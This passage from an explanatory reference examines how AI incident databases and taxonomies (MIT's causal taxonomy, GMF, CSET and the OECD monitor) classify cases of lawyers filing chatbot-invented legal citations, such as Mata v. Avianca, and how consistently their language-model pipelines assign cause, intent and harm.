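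The AI Incident Database still uses an older definition of "Other", which covers causes that are ambiguous or are neither human nor AI, and gives the chain of software tools used to build a language model as its example. The 2026 definition expressly includes risks that arise from the interaction between people and AI, so it seems to fit human-mediated harm. Only 8 of the 988 coded incidents are under "Other", compared with 699 under AI and 281 under human. In the repository itself, Slattery and colleagues put 21 percent of the coded risks under "Other". Some of this gap is expected, because a sentence in a risk framework is often vaguer about causes than a news story about a particular lawyer.

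Moving every false citation to "Other" would not help much. The 2026 definition of "Other" includes both interactions between people and AI and cases where nobody knows the cause, so a search for one would also return the other. Separate fields for what the system and the person each contributed would keep the information that a single field discards. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning risks to human or AI sources is a simplification, because many risks come from both. They also say they have not formally tested whether independent users can apply the categories reliably.

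The choice of main cause also affects statistics. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that the proportion of incidents attributed to humans rather than AI has risen every year since 2021. Much of that rise may well be real, since the tracker also reports growth in fraud and in incidents involving image, voice and video generators, where a person usually intends the harm. For false citations, however, both a person and an AI contribute to the harm, so the human share could rise or fall simply because a new model classifies the incidents differently.

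### An intent code without an owner

The intent code records whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of "pursuing a goal", but the definition does not specify whose goal. In a false-citation case, it could be, among others, the developer's goal of making a useful product, the lawyer's goal of winning a motion, or the chatbot's goal, if it makes sense to speak of one, which may be whatever its training rewarded.

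The AI Incident Database's examples do not make clear whose intent counts. Its example of an intentional risk is an AI that someone has programmed to act deceptively or to show bias, so the intent is the programmer's. Its example of an unintentional risk is an AI system that "inadvertently" develops biases because its training data were incomplete. "Inadvertently" could describe the developers, who did not want the biases, or the system.

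The intent presumably belongs to whichever entity the coder has named as the main cause. If so, "unintentional" means different things in different rows. In *Lacey*, where the main cause is human, it means that the lawyers did not expect the brief to contain false citations. In *Mata*, where the main cause is AI, it describes ChatGPT and does not record Schwartz's state of mind. A researcher who filters for unintentional incidents gets both and may assume they were all honest mistakes by users.

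If the code instead always describes the person, Mata is difficult for another reason. Schwartz may have expected the citations in the March filing to be real, but by the time of the April affidavit he had strong reason to doubt them. If misleading the judge was by then a likely result of filing the affidavit, it was arguably an "expected outcome" even if Schwartz did not want it, because the definition refers only to what someone expected. "Unintentional" suits the first filing better than the second, but the entry has one intent code for both.

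A similar problem arises with developers. A company that releases a chatbot may know that some of its answers will be false without knowing which ones. Whether a false citation counts as an expected outcome then depends on whether "outcome" means false answers in general or that particular invented case, and the definition doesn't specify which. Most people would probably choose "unintentional" for all ten entries. That label is a reasonable summary of how the press covered them, but it can't be used as evidence about any particular person's honesty.

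### Causes "presented" in the reports

The AI Incident Database defines the entity field as the entity that "is presented as the main cause of the risk". The definitions of the intent and timing fields also use "presented". This wording suited the original purpose of the causal taxonomy, which Slattery and colleagues describe as categorising how existing frameworks attribute risks to sources. They were coding lists of possible risks, so they had authors' statements about what might go wrong but no events to investigate.

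Reports of an incident may present its causes badly or disagree about them. The AI Incident Database lists 58 reports on Mata. One headline is "ChatGPT Causes Legal Chaos After Making Up Cases To Ease Lawyer's Workload", while another, from the legal news site Above the Law, includes the phrase "Stop Blaming ChatGPT For This Bad Brief". Judging by their headlines, most of the reports appeared before Castel's sanctions opinion, when Schwartz was still apologising and facing possible punishment. A coder who records the cause as the reports present it will therefore give much more weight to the early coverage than to the judge's later findings.

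*Ko v. Li* can be used to test how much this matters, because its codes differ from those of most other entries. Something about either the case or the reports on it makes a human the better choice of main cause.

The seriousness of the lawyer's conduct does not explain the difference. Judge Castel found bad faith in *Mata*, yet the database codes AI as the main cause. Justice Myers had not found that Jisuh Lee was dishonest when the two reports on *Ko* appeared.

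Doubt about whether anyone used AI is a better candidate explanation for the codes. If it was unclear whether AI had invented the citations, naming the person who filed them as the main cause would be cautious. Two of the three entries where AI use was only suspected or possible, *Ko* and Hancock, have a human main cause, compared with one of the seven entries that treat AI use as established. But the third, *Whiting*, has AI as its main cause, even though it closely resembles *Ko* on this point. In both cases a court found nonexistent authorities, asked about AI and did not get a clear answer. With so few entries, changing the code for Hancock alone would remove much of the pattern.

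A coder's doubt about the AI also doesn't explain why *Ko* has 7.3 instead of 3.1. Under both definitions, an AI system did something wrong, so that doubt would be no reason to choose one over the other. The human cause doesn't explain the choice either, because *Lacey* and Hancock are coded with both a human cause and 3.1.

The doubt about AI use did not last. Charlotin's database has an entry for a later ruling in *Ko*, dated May 28, 2025, which lists ChatGPT as the tool and counts three fabricated authorities. By then, Myers thought press coverage had already served the purpose of further contempt proceedings. The AI Incident Database's entry still has only two reports, the judge's order of May 6 and an article from the legal technology site LawNext. If doubt about AI use led to the human code, the code reflects what people knew in early May.

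The AI Incident Database attaches the same LawNext article to *Ko* and *Concord v. Anthropic*, which allows a slightly more direct test of whether the reports' wording affects the main cause. The article opens by describing nonexistent citations "generated by AI tools", yet the main cause is human in *Ko* and AI in *Concord*. If wording explains the difference, it must be the wording of the other reports. The other report on *Ko* is the judge's order, which concerns what Lee filed and the duties she owed to the court. The other two on *Concord* are news stories, and TechCrunch's headline describes a lawyer apologising "after Claude hallucinated a legal citation". A model reading these texts to identify the main cause could easily give different answers for the two cases. The comparison is imperfect, however, because Anthropic's lawyers had also admitted that Claude introduced the errors.

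In the other entries, headline wording predicts the codes poorly. The headlines on *Whiting* are all about sanctions, and one refers to "Attorney Misconduct", but the main cause is coded as AI. In the headline of the only report on the Manchester case, the litigant is the one who acts, presenting false citations "after asking ChatGPT", but the code is again AI. In *Concord* itself, the lawyers take the blame in a Reuters headline. Headlines are only a small part of what the model reads, however, and the full articles may point more clearly to one cause.

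The codes fit slightly better with whether the chatbot is known. The main cause is AI in all five entries that name a chatbot without expressing doubt (or, in Cohen's case, on the user's own account). It is also AI in the Walmart case, where two headlines name ChatGPT although the editor did not. All the human codes belong to entries where the product is unknown or only a possibility. Reporters can write "ChatGPT made up the cases" if they know which chatbot was involved, but will probably write about the lawyer if they don't. However, this pattern was found after the fact in ten entries, and *Whiting* does not fit it. It also doesn't separate the wording of the reports from the facts of the case, because whether anyone knows the product is one of those facts.

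The difference could also be due to chance. In its June 2026 pilot, MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents to see how often it gave the same rating. Averaged over all five classification tasks, the most consistent model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 94 percent and the least consistent, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 69 percent. Sonnet 4 was also tested, so its score presumably falls between those two. With that much variation, one or two odd codes among ten entries would not be surprising. Different versions of Claude may also have coded different entries, since Mylius's tool used the latest version of Sonnet at the time.

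The facts explain the *Ko* codes badly, because the incident with the most similar facts has the opposite main cause. The wording explains them somewhat better, mainly because the judge's order is an unusual report, but chance remains a serious possibility. The justification stored with the code may show which details influenced the model's choice, but a model can produce a plausible justification even when something else determined the choice. A better test would be to run the pipeline on *Ko* many times with the judge's order, without it, and with the ruling of May 28 in its place. If the main cause changed with the documents but stayed the same across repeated runs on the same documents, the wording would be the likelier explanation.

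## Hand-applied taxonomies of technical failure and human involvement

Human annotators have also coded parts of the AI Incident Database, using schemes with more fields than MIT's. The database's *List of taxonomies* has three schemes that contributors have applied to its incidents. The first is MIT's, whose codes come from a language model. The second, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), describes the technical reasons a system failed. The third, the AI Harm Taxonomy of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the harm and how the system contributed to it.

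### Goals, Methods and Failures

News reports seldom explain why an AI system went wrong. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) proposed the GMF taxonomy in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* so that experts could infer the likely technical causes and state how sure they were. Annotators choose labels from three linked lists. Goals describe what the system was for, such as translation or face recognition. Methods describe how it was built, for example with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots. Failure causes are technical reasons for the harm, such as bias in the training data.

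The annotator starts with the system's goal, which is usually clear from the reports, and looks up earlier incidents with the same goal. The annotator uses the methods recorded for those incidents, along with expertise, to infer which methods the system probably used, then searches again by method to find likely failure causes. Each step involves more inference than the one before. Because older labels inform newer ones, an early mistake could spread to similar incidents.

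Each label is either "known" or "potential". According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, a known technical failure "almost certainly" contributed to what went wrong, while a potential one "probably" did. A merely conceivable cause should therefore get no label. To justify a label, the annotator attaches one or more passages from the reports and can add a comment explaining the reasoning. Pittaras and McGregor consider these comments especially important when a label required a lot of expertise or research.

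The first batch covered 41 incidents, and about half of the labels were only potential. Annotators can assign several failure causes to an incident, and the average was 3.78, whereas MIT's scheme requires them to pick a single main cause.

All of these causes are technical, however. Pittaras and McGregor applied the labels from the perspective of machine learning engineers and planned to add other perspectives later, including human factors. The database lists GMF as covering "technological and process factors", but its fields cover only goals, technologies and technical failures, so there is no field for recording that a lawyer didn't check a citation.

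The obvious label for an invented citation is "Misinformation Generation Hazard", which the AI Incident Database counts as a known failure in 36 incidents. "Generalization Failure" (known in 68) and "Limited Dataset" (potential in 26) might also fit. The page does not define the individual labels, so these suggestions are based on their names. "Misinformation Generation Hazard" mostly describes the output and would suit almost any false statement by a chatbot. The other two come closer to explaining the error, but applying them would require knowing something about how the model was trained and where it fails. GMF has no fixed set of labels, so annotators can also create new ones.

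### CSET's fields for causation, intent and autonomy

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out the framework behind CSET's taxonomy. An AI harm has four required elements: an entity, a harm or reasonable chance of harm that the entity experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and that harm. The system does not have to be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have happened if the system had been absent or had behaved differently.

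In 2017, a driverless metro train in Delhi ran into a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase do not count this as an AI harm, because the behaviour of the train's AI had no part in the crash. They do count the 2018 collision in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian, because the car's model had trouble classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised her too late.

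An incident can fall within the framework even if it involves human error. Hoffmann and Frase say that harm can also come about when users make mistakes in operating an AI system. The test is whether the system's behaviour contributed to the harm. The Delhi example fails this test because the staff's mistake had nothing to do with anything the AI did. A lawyer who files cases invented by an AI system has relied on its output, so these false citations pass the test.

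The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* defines a slightly weaker test than the framework for the field that annotators fill in. They answer "Yes" if they can link the technology's behaviour directly to the harm and the harm "may not have occurred" had the technology acted differently, whereas the framework's wording is "would not have occurred". An annotator could thus answer "Yes" even for a lawyer so careless that he might have filed false citations without a chatbot.

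Annotators can also answer "Maybe" when the link is unclear, which the party fields don't allow. For example, they could code the London housing case as "Maybe" to record the doubt about AI use.

The question in the intent field is whether someone "intentionally developed or deployed" the AI to perform the harm. The field's definition, however, covers only whether the system "was designed to do harm" and, if so, whether the reported harm was the expected one. Under that definition, the answer for a general-purpose chatbot is "No" whatever its user intended. But the question also covers deployment, so if someone deliberately had a chatbot forge case law, an annotator might answer "Yes" on the grounds that this person deployed it to do harm.

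That would depend on who counts as the deployer. The database's party fields list the lawyer who consulted ChatGPT as the deployer. But *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann 2025), a later CSET report, gives ChatGPT as an example of a system that OpenAI both develops and deploys, and calls the people who talk to it users. If CSET's annotators used "deployer" in the same way, they would code even a lawyer's deliberate forgery as "No".

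CSET's autonomy field comes closest to describing human-mediated harm. It has three levels:

- Autonomy1: the system operates independently, with no simultaneous human oversight, interaction or intervention.
- Autonomy2: the system operates independently, but a person can observe its decisions and override them in real time.
- Autonomy3: the system provides information to a person "who actively chooses to proceed" with it.

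A chatbot that suggests cases to a lawyer is at Autonomy3 because the lawyer decides what to file with the court. A researcher could use this level to find incidents in which a person acted on a system's output, and narrow the search with another field that marks misinformation and other detrimental content. The results would still need sorting by hand, because Autonomy3 describes how the work was divided between the person and the system. An incident would have the same code whether the lawyer checked every citation and missed a false one or checked none.

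None of CSET's fields records user error or failure to verify. Annotators could mention either in the free-text notes but are not required to, so a missing note would not show that the person had checked the AI's output.

CSET's first edition also lacked such a field, though two of the fields defined on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page look relevant. "Nature of end user" records whether the system was primarily meant to benefit experts or amateurs, so ChatGPT would presumably be coded "Amateur" even when an experienced lawyer was using it. "Probable level of intent" has the options "Accident", "Deliberate or expected" and "Unclear". An incident is "Deliberate or expected" if the system acted more or less as at least one of the people or entities responsible for it expected. As with MIT's intent code, a developer's expectation that some answers will be false could count, and a lawyer's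 honest mistake would then get the same code as deliberate fraud.

### Coverage

The number of incidents each scheme covers is harder to establish, because the database's pages on GMF and CSET give counts for individual labels but no totals. GMF covers at least 74 incidents, the number labeled "Visual Object Detection". The total is probably higher, because the five most common known goals account for 110 labels. At the first batch's average of 1.2 goals per incident, those five goals alone would represent about 90 incidents.

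According to Hoffmann, more than 200 incidents have been coded under CSET's current taxonomy. The sector counts on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page add up to 268, but an incident can belong to several sectors, so they probably cover fewer incidents. Another 100 codings used the taxonomy's first edition, and some of them may concern the same incidents. The database had more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. Hoffmann also notes that CSET did not choose its incidents at random, so its counts cannot be used to estimate how common a problem is in the database.

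Mata has neither GMF nor CSET codes. Annotators probably coded no citation cases in the early batches, because CSET created the first edition of its taxonomy in 2021, and Pittaras and McGregor described their 41 incidents in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Mata is incident 541, and Hoffmann and Frase counted just over 540 incidents in the whole database in June 2023, when Castel sanctioned the lawyers.

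Annotators may have coded other citation cases since then. GMF lists 18 incidents with a chatbot as the known goal, and CSET lists eight in professional, scientific and technical activities, the sector that would normally include law firms. The counts do not show whether either group includes a citation case.

### *Mata v. Avianca* coded by hand

The codes in this table are this reference's own exercise. They do not come from the database or from either scheme's annotators.

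| Scheme | Field | Code for Mata | What the annotator would have to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMF | Known AI goal | Chatbot | Very little |
| GMF | Known AI technology | Transformer | Very little, since the "T" in ChatGPT stands for it |
| GMF | Known technical failure | Misinformation Generation Hazard | How broadly to read the label |
| GMF | Potential technical failure | None | Why ChatGPT invented cases |
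| CSET | Involves an AI system | Yes | Nothing |
| CSET | Direct link to the harm | Yes | Which harm the question refers to |
| CSET | Detrimental content | Yes | Whether invented case law counts as misinformation |
| CSET | Developed or deployed to do harm | No | Who deployed ChatGPT, if deployment counts |
| CSET | Autonomy level | Autonomy3 | Very little |
| CSET | Sector | Professional, scientific and technical activities | Whether the sector is the lawyer's or the chatbot's |

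Under GMF, an annotator can easily justify the misinformation label with a passage from a report. The HuffPost article attached to the AI Incident Database entry, for example, describes ChatGPT as having "a tendency to fabricate information". This supports the claim that the output was false, but does not explain how ChatGPT produced it. To add "Limited Dataset", an annotator would have to assume that ChatGPT invented cases because it was trained on too little case law, when it might equally have invented them after training on a great deal. The potential-failure field is therefore better left empty, although an annotator who knew more about language models might disagree.

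The BBC article on the case quotes Schwartz as saying he was "unaware that its content could be false". Anyone trying to explain the incident would want to record that statement, but GMF has no label that it would support, so it could only go into a comment on a technical label.

Under CSET's scheme, ChatGPT's output has a straightforward link to the time Avianca's lawyers spent looking for the cases, since they would not have had to search for fake decisions if it had returned real ones or none. The link to the fine is less direct, because Judge Castel relied so heavily on what the plaintiff's lawyers did after Avianca had questioned the citations. The code is still "Yes", because without the invented cases those lawyers would have had nothing to cover up. The same code therefore describes both a harm that followed almost directly from the output and one that also required weeks of bad decisions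 by two people.

If Schwartz had known in March that the cases were invented and had filed them anyway, the GMF codes would all be the same. So would CSET's codes for the link to the harm and the autonomy level. Only CSET's intent code might change, and only if the annotator followed the wording of the question instead of the definition and regarded Schwartz as the deployer.

### Failures of human oversight

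The 2025 CSET report comes closer to recording that a person failed to check an AI system's output. Hoffmann sorts incidents by six mechanisms of harm. The three intentional ones are harm by design, attacks on AI systems, and misuse, which covers only malicious use. The other three are unintentional. AI failures include errors, malfunctions and bias. Failures of human oversight occur when a person working with an AI system does not notice or overrule its mistakes. Integration harm occurs when a system works as intended but causes harm in the setting where it is deployed.

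Several mechanisms can apply to one incident. A coder could therefore classify Mata as both an AI failure and a failure of human oversight, without deciding whether ChatGPT or Schwartz was the main cause.

One of Hoffmann's examples of failed oversight resembles the citation cases. The testing organisation ETS used voice recognition software to detect people who had taken an English test on someone else's behalf. The software flagged 97 percent of the recordings over three years. ETS staff reviewed the flagged tests and still classified more than half of them as invalid, and the British government cancelled visas based on the results. Hoffmann thinks the reviewers were probably influenced by automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The same bias could explain why a lawyer doesn't look up a case, though ETS had assigned its staff to review the software's results,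 whereas Schwartz had chosen to use ChatGPT himself.

Failure of human oversight is still a broader category than user error. It includes doctors who followed a risk score for opioid misuse because they feared losing their licences if they seemed to prescribe too much. They may have doubted the score but felt unable to overrule it. The boundary between failures of human oversight and AI failures is also blurred. Hoffmann discusses COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, as an AI failure because of its racial bias, even though judges made the decisions and one admitted that the score had influenced him to give a harsher sentence. A coder who followed that example could classify a false citation as an AI failure and omit the lawyer's role.

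The scheme also simplifies intent. Hoffmann acknowledges that many incidents lie between accident and deliberate harm, including those caused by negligence or reckless disregard. In borderline cases she assumes the harm was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. Castel's finding of bad faith would be evidence that the lawyers were dishonest, but not that they used ChatGPT to do harm.

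Hoffmann tested the six mechanisms on a random sample of 200 incidents from the database and found AI failures in 89, more than for any other mechanism. None of the examples she discusses is a false citation, but the sample may well include one. If she drew it from about 1,200 incidents that included the nine citation entries numbered below 1,200 compared in the previous section, the chance of picking at least one was about 80 percent. The published chart gives only totals for each mechanism, so it does not show how she would have coded such a case, and the database does not list the six mechanisms among its applied taxonomies.

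*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) reaches a different result. It covers 499 publicly reported incidents and attributes most of them to problems with how people used the system. The harm often fell on someone other than the user. Part of the difference may be real, since the study covers only generative AI, while Hoffmann's sample also includes systems such as facial recognition and driver assistance. But the categories also differ, and a false citation could count as an AI failure under one scheme and a problem of use under the other.

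## How the OECD monitor decides that a filing is an incident

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor doesn't make anyone choose between an AI failure and a problem of use, because its definition of an incident accepts either. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, count an event as an AI incident if an AI system's "development, use or malfunction" has led, "directly or indirectly", to at least one of four kinds of harm:

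- injury or other harm to people's health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of legal obligations "intended to protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights"
- harm to communities, property or the environment

The OECD counts near misses as AI hazards rather than incidents, so it is a hazard when a lawyer spots an invented case before filing the brief.

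The OECD's definition covers harm that an AI system leads to "indirectly", which includes harm that occurs through a person's actions. CSET's framework is stricter and requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. Under the OECD's definition, the harm can result from the system's development, use or malfunction. Consulting a chatbot is a use, and inventing a case may be a malfunction. Either is enough, so a coder can call the event an incident without deciding whether it arose from use or malfunction, or whether anyone was at fault.

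In clarifying the definition, Perset and Aranda explain that "use" covers uses outside a system's intended purposes and "intentional or unintentional misuse". Having a chatbot forge case law and forgetting to check its citations therefore both count as use. The clarifications don't explain what counts as a malfunction. One could call an invented case a malfunction because the user needed a real one, or argue that the chatbot was working normally, since it produces likely text whether or not the text is true.

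It is harder to decide whether a false citation causes any of the four harms. If the other side spends money looking for the cited case, that counts as harm to property, because Perset and Aranda include financial harm in that category. It is less clear whether a court's wasted time counts as harm. A lawyer who misleads a judge has breached a legal obligation, but the definition covers only obligations that protect certain rights. The duty of honesty to the court arguably protects the right to a fair trial, though not every false citation puts that right at risk.

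### From news articles to an entry

The OECD introduced its current procedure in November 2024. The methodology page had the same text in the OECD's version of September 2025 and in that of December 2026. As the OECD describes it there, the procedure has five steps:

1. Event Registry, the commercial news service, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes only events tagged with AI-related concepts, such as generative AI or facial recognition.
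2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reads a summary of each event and filters out those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. GPT-4o, a larger model, then classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models classify every article in the event separately, this time from the article's own text. The event takes the most common label among its articles. If none of them is an incident or a hazard, the event becomes "unrelated".
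4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in fields such as severity, harm type and affected stakeholders. It works from three articles, chosen from different outlets according to how each outlet ranks in its own country.
5. The pipeline finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

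The OECD says in one place that its monitor records about 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another about 30. The total on the front page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* rose from roughly 14,900 in May 2026 to about 19,533 in early December, an increase of between 20 and 25 a day.

The monitor collects articles on an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. This matters for false citations because courts usually take longer than that to rule. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel found bad faith four weeks after Schwartz admitted that he had used ChatGPT. The model writes the summary and fills in the fields when the event enters the monitor. Unless the similarity check links the later coverage to that event, a finding like Castel's will start a new entry, and the first one will still describe what reporters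 knew in the first few days.

Each entry, and each article listed under it, also has a short paragraph explaining its label. These rationales are the closest thing the monitor has to a cause code, but the methodology page doesn't mention them. It also omits the label "complementary information", which is discussed in many rationales and given to some articles. By December 2026 some rationales also referred to a "Beneficial Use" category. Perhaps the OECD has added categories without updating the page.

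The gap makes it unclear how the third step counts complementary information. Read literally, the rule treats it as neither an incident nor a hazard, so an event whose articles all got this label would be classed as "unrelated" and left out of the monitor. If only one newspaper covered a false citation, whether the monitor lists the case could then depend on a single label.

### "Misuse" and "malfunction"

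In *US Lawyers Sanctioned for Submitting AI-Generated Fake Legal Citations*, its September 2025 entry on lawyers in California and New Jersey, the OECD blames the user. According to the entry's rationale, ChatGPT generated fake citations and an attorney submitted them "without verification", which the next sentence calls "misuse of AI".

The OECD's rationale for the State Farm case, in *AI-Generated Fake Case Law Submitted in California Insurance Lawsuit*, attributes the fault to the software, which "malfunctioned by hallucinating false case law". Neither the summary nor the rationale mentions that anyone failed to check the output. But Jacquelene Robinson, the lawyer who used the tool, had admitted that she didn't check it. She told the court that seven citations across eight filings were to cases that didn't exist, CalMatters reported. She had wrongly believed that the tool, Irys, was connected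 to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself.

Robinson thought the software had checked the citations, so her mistake may be more forgivable than submitting ChatGPT's citations unchecked. That would be a reason to describe the two lawyers differently, but the State Farm rationale doesn't mention it. The monitor could also distinguish a legal research tool, which fails at its one purpose when it invents cases, from a general chatbot like ChatGPT, but it doesn't do so consistently. In the OECD's *Chicago Housing Authority Lawyers Cite Fake AI-Generated Case in Court Filing*, which involves ChatGPT, the rationale first calls the unverified citation "misuse" and later attributes the harm to the system's "malfunction or misuse".

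Other entries use "misuse" in the same way. The rationale for the Walmart hoverboard case refers to the "use and misuse of AI" (the OECD's *Morgan & Morgan Lawyers Sanctioned for AI-Generated Fake Case Citations*). The rationale for *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, the Mississippi case in which the judge removed all four lawyers, refers to "misuse of AI outputs", and according to the summary, the lawyers had not verified the content (the OECD's *Mississippi Lawyers Sanctioned for Submitting AI-Generated Fake Legal Citations*). "Misuse" in these rationales means a careless failure to verify, and none of them contains an accusation that a lawyer set out to deceive the court.

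The monitor also uses "misuse" to mean deliberate abuse. In an entry from December 2026, prosecutors charged an Indiana state trooper with official misconduct and fraud for allegedly using a licence plate reader to track her ex-husband's car, and the rationale calls this "misuse". That is consistent with Perset and Aranda, who include both kinds, but a researcher who searches the rationales for the word will find the trooper's case alongside those of lawyers who trusted a chatbot.

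Some rationales for false citations contain neither word. One concerns a US government attorney whose Michigan filing included a fake citation, probably from an AI system (the OECD's *US Judge Rebukes DOJ for Submitting AI-Generated Fake Legal Citation* (2026)). The judge had stressed the need to verify AI-generated content, which was enough for "misuse" in other entries. The rationale for a Vancouver lawyer's filing also contains neither word. It includes the phrase "no intent to deceive" but still classifies the event as an incident, because the filing disrupted the proceedings and created extra work for the opposing lawyers (the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Submitting AI-Generated Fake Cases in B.C. Court* (2024)).

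Honesty thus makes no difference to the label, as the definition implies. The free text can still contain evidence of dishonesty. The OECD's *UK Barrister Faces Disciplinary Action for Submitting AI-Generated Fictitious Legal Cases* (2025) records in its summary that the barrister, Chowdhury Rahman, tried to conceal his use of AI. But these entries have no field for intent, so a researcher would have to read the text of each one to distinguish Rahman's case from the Vancouver lawyer's.

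The "AI principles" field, which lists the OECD principles that an event bears on, doesn't reliably show whether the person or the system was at fault. In the State Farm entry, the system "malfunctioned", which would seem to be a problem of robustness, but the field lists only accountability and transparency. It does list "robustness & digital security" in the Walmart entry, where the lawyers misused the system. The pipeline fills in its fields separately from the labels and with a different model, which may be why the two don't match.

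### The Chicago Housing Authority case

In July 2025 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that lawyers for the Chicago Housing Authority had cited a nonexistent case, supplied by ChatGPT, in a post-trial motion to overturn a $24 million jury verdict. The monitor's entry lists seven articles, each with its own rationale. Six have the same headline, "Lawyers for Chicago Housing Authority used ChatGPT to cite nonexistent court case", and are probably copies of the *Tribune* story. The seventh, from *The Real Deal*, has a different headline.

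| Outlet | Date | Word for the cause | Harm, according to the rationale | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chicago Tribune* | July 17 | Malfunction or misuse | To the integrity of the legal process | Incident |
| pantagraph.com | July 17 | Misuse | Disruption, and a breach of duties that protect the right to a fair process | Incident |
| pantagraph.com | July 18 | Misuse | Professional and procedural, with no direct violation of human rights reported | Incident |
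| ArcaMax | July 18 | Misuse | Indirect but material, to the legal process | Incident |
| *Denver Gazette* | July 18 | Neither | Misinformation that damaged the proceedings | Incident |
| *The Real Deal* | July 18 | Misuse | Legal and reputational damage to the housing authority | Incident |
| *Quad-City Times* | July 18 | Malfunction or misuse | No more than a procedural or legal error | Complementary information |

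The *Quad-City Times* rationale describes the same fictitious case and the same failure to check, but treats the harm as too slight to meet the definition. It adds that the firm had taken responsibility and the court was dealing with the matter.

That reading is defensible, and it fits the definition better than the rationale for the second pantagraph.com copy does. There the model found no direct violation of human rights and relied instead on a breach of duties about "professional conduct and legal integrity", although the definition covers only duties that protect certain rights. The first pantagraph.com copy got the same label for the opposite reason, that the filing had breached duties protecting fundamental rights. None of the three rationales, including the one for the *Quad-City Times*, mentions any money the other side spent on responding, which would have been a simpler ground for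 calling the event an incident.

The majority rule kept the event classified as an incident, by six votes to one. If every article had an independent one-in-seven chance of getting the minority label, an event with one article would get that label 14 percent of the time, and an event with seven articles about 1 percent. The true benefit is probably smaller, because copies of one story are not independent and the model may misread the same text more than once. The rule helps least with obscure cases, since fewer outlets cover them.

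The rationale at the top of the entry doesn't mention the vote. It repeats, word for word, the rationale for the *Tribune* article, which is listed first. In three other entries about false citations that show a rationale for each article, the top rationale also copies the first article's. The top rationale therefore gives the model's reasons for labeling one article, not the monitor's overall explanation.

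One event is not enough to show how often the monitor's labels disagree or why they disagreed here. The model may label identical text differently, or the *Quad-City Times* may have cut the story in a way that made the harm look smaller. Published incidents are also a biased sample for studying disagreement, because the majority rule has already removed events in which most of the articles got a different label.

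A larger entry from the following month, the OECD's *Judge Criticizes Lawyers for Filing AI-Generated, Error-Filled Legal Documents in Murder Case* (2025), shows the same pattern. Lawyers for a 16-year-old murder defendant in Melbourne had filed documents with invented citations and quotations, which delayed the case by a day. Of the entry's 25 articles, 24 have the incident label. The monitor again labels the exception, an article from the *Brisbane Times*, complementary information, and again gives the rationale that the harm was merely procedural.

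The words for the cause vary much more. Twelve of the Melbourne articles have the same headline apart from spelling, "Australian lawyer apologizes for AI-generated errors in murder case", so they are probably versions of one agency story. Two of their rationales give misuse as the cause, two give malfunction, two give "malfunction or misuse", and six contain neither word. The monitor labels all twelve as incidents.

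So the label is fairly stable, but the explanation varies. If near-identical reports of one filing can produce either word, then finding "misuse" in the September 2025 entry and "malfunctioned" in the State Farm entry is weak evidence that the cases differed. Counting the two words to learn whether lawyers or chatbots cause more false citations would mostly measure the model's choice of phrase.

### Entries that cover more than one case

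The definition of an incident includes a "series of events", and some entries cover a trend. The OECD's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Practice Lead to Court Sanctions and Fines* (2025) is based largely on stories about people who use chatbots in place of lawyers, some of them successfully. Its rationale mentions "multiple documented cases" of sanctions and attributes the harm to "malfunction or misuse", which is at least reasonable for a mixed group of cases. Four of its five articles are labeled as incidents. The fifth, an AzerNews article about people winning with AI's help, is labeled complementary information because the model found no harm in it. The OECD's *Generative AI Hallucinations Undermine Legal Proceedings* (2024) is another general entry.

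An entry based on a trend story like this may repeat filings that the monitor already lists separately, so counting entries can overstate the number of cases. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found 77 entries in the monitor for US cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, but only three individual cases after removing duplicates and composite stories. They also expect the four-day limit to split single incidents across several entries, since follow-up articles can appear months or years later. Their co-authors include people behind the AI Incident Database and the MIT tracker, but the OECD's own warning about late articles supports them on this point. False citations may be easier to count accurately than self-harm cases because each one leaves a court record with a case name, though nobody seems to have done the same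 count for them.

The monitor can also combine separate cases into one incident. The OECD's *Law Firms Sanctioned Over AI-Generated Fake Citations in Brief* (2025) covers *Lacey v. State Farm*, the sanctions case against two firms that were suing the insurer. But one of its eleven articles, from The Register, is about *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which a different firm, representing Anthropic, had filed errors made by Claude. Both stories broke in the same week and involved lawyers, California courts and false citations, so a method that compares summaries could easily confuse them. The rationale for the Register article gives Claude's "malfunction" as the cause, while several rationales for the *Lacey* articles give the firms' "misuse". A reader who thought all the rationales described *Lacey* would wrongly conclude that the model's explanations of that case were inconsistent, when some of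 the difference comes from *Concord*.

*Mata* also shares an OECD entry with another story. The entry's title, *Federal Judge Bans Unverified AI-Generated Legal Filings After ChatGPT Hallucination Incident*, refers to Judge Brantley Starr, who responded to the news by requiring lawyers in his own court to certify that they had checked any AI-generated text. The summary names Schwartz but not LoDuca, Castel or the case, and the rationale refers to "misuse of AI-generated content in court". The entry omits the April affidavit and the finding of bad faith. A reader might well think that Schwartz had appeared before Starr.

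### A monitor built for breadth and speed

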